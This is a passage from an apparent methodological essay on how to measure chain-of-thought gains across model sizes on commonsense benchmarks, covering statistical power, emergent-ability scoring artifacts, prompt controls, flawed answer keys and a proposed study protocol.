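Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of √(1.3² + 0.8²), or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen that margin to 4.4 points.

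A margin of 3 points is large compared with typical commonsense gains. The average gain in Sprague and colleagues' experiment was 0.9 points. After correction for unreadable answers, every Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 gain on CommonsenseQA was within 2 points of zero. A single run on CommonsenseQA could hardly detect a trend among gains that small. With StrategyQA's 2,290 questions, the margin would fall to about 2.2 points if the fix and break rates stayed the same.

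At those rates, an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between two models' gains requires about 900 questions. A 3-point difference requires about 2,500 and a 2-point difference about 5,700. The validation sets of CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, PIQA and WinoGrande together contain 6,280 questions. Pooling them would make a 2-point difference detectable, but it would hide any variation in results between the benchmarks.

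Sampling error can raise or lower a measured gain, and it is larger for small models because reasoning changes more of their answers. The most extreme gain in a series will therefore often belong to a small model by chance alone.

Averaging several sampled answers per question reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a paired standard error of 4 points, which falls to 1 to 2 points with averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's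 behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

Several answers to one question don't count as several questions, because their errors are correlated. Errors are also correlated when a benchmark asks many questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate standard errors for grouped questions.

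### Can scoring create a sudden jump?

Even with enough questions, all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a threshold. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains this with a simple model. It assumes that the average loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α). If all *k* tokens of an answer must be right, the probability of a correct answer is roughly the one-token probability to the power *k*.

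If all five tokens of an answer must be correct, raising the probability of getting each one right from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.95 raises accuracy from 8% to 33% and then 77%. The steady improvement per token looks like a late, steep rise in ability.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether abrupt gains with model size can result from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Accuracy on long answers rose abruptly with size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact string match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

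Single-letter answers don't involve multiplying token probabilities, but multiple-choice scoring can still turn a small change in probability into a large change in score. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Average accuracy on a benchmark would jump only if many questions crossed this point at nearly the same model size, and would rise smoothly if they crossed at different sizes.

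Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced the multiple-choice scoring rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. LaMDA's apparent jumps in performance disappeared on the tasks they checked. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, even with the Brier score, performance on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, began to improve only once a model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

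Researchers also disagree about how to count jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes would fall below the threshold that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) give a different reason why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they tested five model families on twelve benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. On their main example, a science benchmark, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training computation for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options. A larger model may assign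 a higher probability to the right answer but increase a wrong answer's probability even more. Using the Brier score didn't solve this problem.

The 2023 argument applies better to the reasoning steps than to the final answer letter. If a StrategyQA question needs three steps and a model gets each right with probability *s*, it completes the chain with probability *s*³. If it guesses whenever the chain fails, its accuracy is ½ + ½*s*³, which rises from 61% to 76% and 86% as *s* goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.9. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore make the gain grow faster at larger sizes, although yes/no guessing makes the curve less steep. CommonsenseQA questions usually need fewer dependent steps, so they should show this effect less.

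The Brier score may not smooth the results after chain of thought, because a model that has already written its conclusion may give that option a probability near 1. Sampling several chains and recording the share that reach the right answer gives a more useful continuous score.

A jump can also reflect one unusual training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained from different random seeds formed separate clusters on an addition task, even with a continuous score. Developers usually release one model per size, so outside researchers can't tell how much of the difference between neighbouring sizes is due to chance. The best available check is whether the same jump appears in a second model family.

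### What to put on the horizontal axis

Larger models in a series often get more training data. Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *T*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of training tokens. Gemma 7B has 3.5 times as many parameters as Gemma 2B and trained on three times as many tokens, so it used about ten times as much computation. The eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size. But they are old and weak, so many may score near chance on harder benchmarks.

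Parameter counts are also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only some of them for each token. Qwen 3.5 has an ordinary 9-billion-parameter version, a 35-billion version with about 3 billion active, and a 125-billion version with 10 billion active. The 35-billion version is the middle one by total parameters but has the fewest active, so switching counts could reverse part of a trend. Researchers should plot both counts or use only models that activate all their parameters.

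Measured capability may predict the gain better than any of these. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the most important alone captured nearly 80%. They then fitted one S-shaped curve to GSM8K accuracy without chain of thought and another to accuracy with it:

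*A* = σ(β · *S* + α)

Here *S* is the list of a model's capability scores, β and α are fitted numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and tested them on 30 trained with more. The curves predicted accuracy fairly well with and without chain of thought, and more reliably than parameter count or training computation did.

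The gain is the vertical distance between the two curves. If both approach the same maximum and the chain-of-thought curve rises first, the gain must grow and then shrink. The StrategyQA results from PaLM and Llama 3.1 suggest this pattern.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, not on a commonsense benchmark. In their GSM8K fit, chain-of-thought accuracy depended more on general knowledge and programming ability than direct accuracy did. Better scores on commonsense tests such as WinoGrande didn't necessarily go with larger gains. To predict GSM8K results, Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the capability scores. A commonsense version would likewise have to leave out WinoGrande, HellaSwag and similar tests.

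Substituting direct accuracy on the same benchmark creates a false downward slope, because bad luck that lowers a model's direct score by 2 points also raises its measured gain by 2 points. Ariel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring accuracy and gain with different prompt templates. Measuring them on different halves of the questions as well would remove the error that comes from the choice of questions.

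### Prompts and extra computation

A prompt tuned on a large model may work poorly on smaller ones, making the gain appear to grow with size. Tuning on a small model could have the opposite effect. Researchers should therefore test every model size with the same templates and worked examples, chosen before the test.

The number of templates matters most when gains are small. On Ariel and colleagues' three main benchmarks, the same model gained more under two randomly chosen templates for 92 to 96% of model pairs. On HotpotQA, where chain of thought hardly helped, this fell to 87%. Commonsense benchmarks probably resemble HotpotQA in this respect.

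Written reasoning also uses more computation than a direct answer. One control for this is to vote over several direct answers. If they all come from the same prompt, the vote will usually have little effect on a multiple-choice question, because with enough samples the most common letter is the one the model gives the highest probability, and greedy decoding finds that letter in a single attempt. The direct answers should therefore come from different templates, worked examples or orders of the options. Another control replaces the reasoning with a row of dots, though this matches only the number of tokens.

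A limit on output length can bias a comparison between model sizes. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models on MATH-500 with their thinking modes on, and the average score fell from 85.5% to 51.7% when the researchers cut outputs at 3,072 tokens. If small models write longer reasoning than large ones, such a limit will lower their gains more. Researchers should report the average output length at each model size and the share of answers that reached the limit.

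### Wrong answer keys and familiar questions

Some commonsense questions have no clearly right answer, so the highest score a model can meaningfully reach is below 100%. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had people rate the plausibility of each answer option on its own for 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa. In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the option with the highest rating was not the one in the answer key. One example is a question about how Ash will feel after passing a test that Ash had failed the first time. The raters found "proud" most plausible, but the key gives another option.

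When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key in over 87% of cases, so the 22.4% figure doesn't mean that 22.4% of the keys are wrong. On the CommonsenseQA questions, the majority matched the key 92.6% of the time where the plausibility ratings agreed with the key and 70.4% where they didn't. The nine language models matched it 82.8% and 63.4% of the time on average.

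If the majority's overall score of 87.4% were the true maximum on CommonsenseQA, reasoning would have removed 8% of PaLM 8B's avoidable errors and 19% of PaLM 540B's. The benefit would then grow with model size, whereas it looked almost constant with a maximum of 100%. The lower maximum is only a rough guess from a small sample, and a model can exceed it by learning the habits of the people who wrote the answer key. Still, the difference shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed maximum when scores are close to it.

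Researchers need to check only the questions where reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. That would be about 260 of 1,221 for the small invented model and 96 for the large one. The raters shouldn't know which way the answer changed.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can also reduce headroom. If larger models memorise more of the answers, their direct scores rise and their gains appear to shrink. Hu and Frank, who also studied differences between methods, saw no strong reason to think contamination would favour one method over another. That assumption seems less safe for reasoning prompts, because a memorised answer probably helps most when the model answers immediately. The best remedy is to test the models on questions written after their training data was collected.

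### A protocol for one size series

A study could apply these controls to the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models at 0.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models all activate every parameter and cover most of the range of sizes in which the evidence conflicts.

1. **Questions.** Use all 6,280 validation questions from CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, PIQA and WinoGrande, and the 2,290 from StrategyQA. Add about 900 new commonsense questions. Analyse each benchmark separately before pooling any of them.
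2. **Conditions.** Test forced direct answers, requested direct answers and zero-shot chain of thought. Then test worked examples with answers only and the same examples with reasoning. In a sixth condition, give every model the same reasoning, written by the 14-billion-parameter model, with the final answer removed. Differences between sizes in that condition can't come from who wrote the text.
3. **Prompts.** Run each condition with the same eight templates at every size, and fix them in advance. Sample one chain per template at the same temperature for all models. Set the length limit high enough that fewer than 1% of answers reach it.
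4. **Scoring.** In every condition except the requested one, end with the same cue and take the most probable option letter. Score the requested answers from their text with both a strict and a tolerant rule, and report the share that each can read.
5. **Comparisons at no extra cost.** Use flips between direct templates to estimate how many answers change through wording alone. Compare chain of thought with a vote over the eight forced direct answers.
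6. **Analysis.** Average each question's score over the templates, then calculate the gain and its standard error across questions. For two sizes, subtract one model's gain from the other's on each question before averaging. Plot the gains against parameters, training computation and a capability score that excludes these benchmarks.
7. **Criteria.** Decide beforehand what would count as no gain, for example a 90% range entirely between −2 and 2 points. The large invented model has a range of −0.2 to 2.4, so its result would show neither a gain nor the absence of one.
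8. **Reporting.** For each size and benchmark, give both accuracies, the gain with its standard error, the fix and break rates, the share of errors removed, the share of readable answers and the average output length. Release the individual answers so that others can repeat the calculations.

The design requires about 450,000 answers per model, which is realistic given that Ariel and colleagues ran 556,708 requests on each of their six larger models. If the five models show a trend, the next step is to run the same protocol on a second model family.
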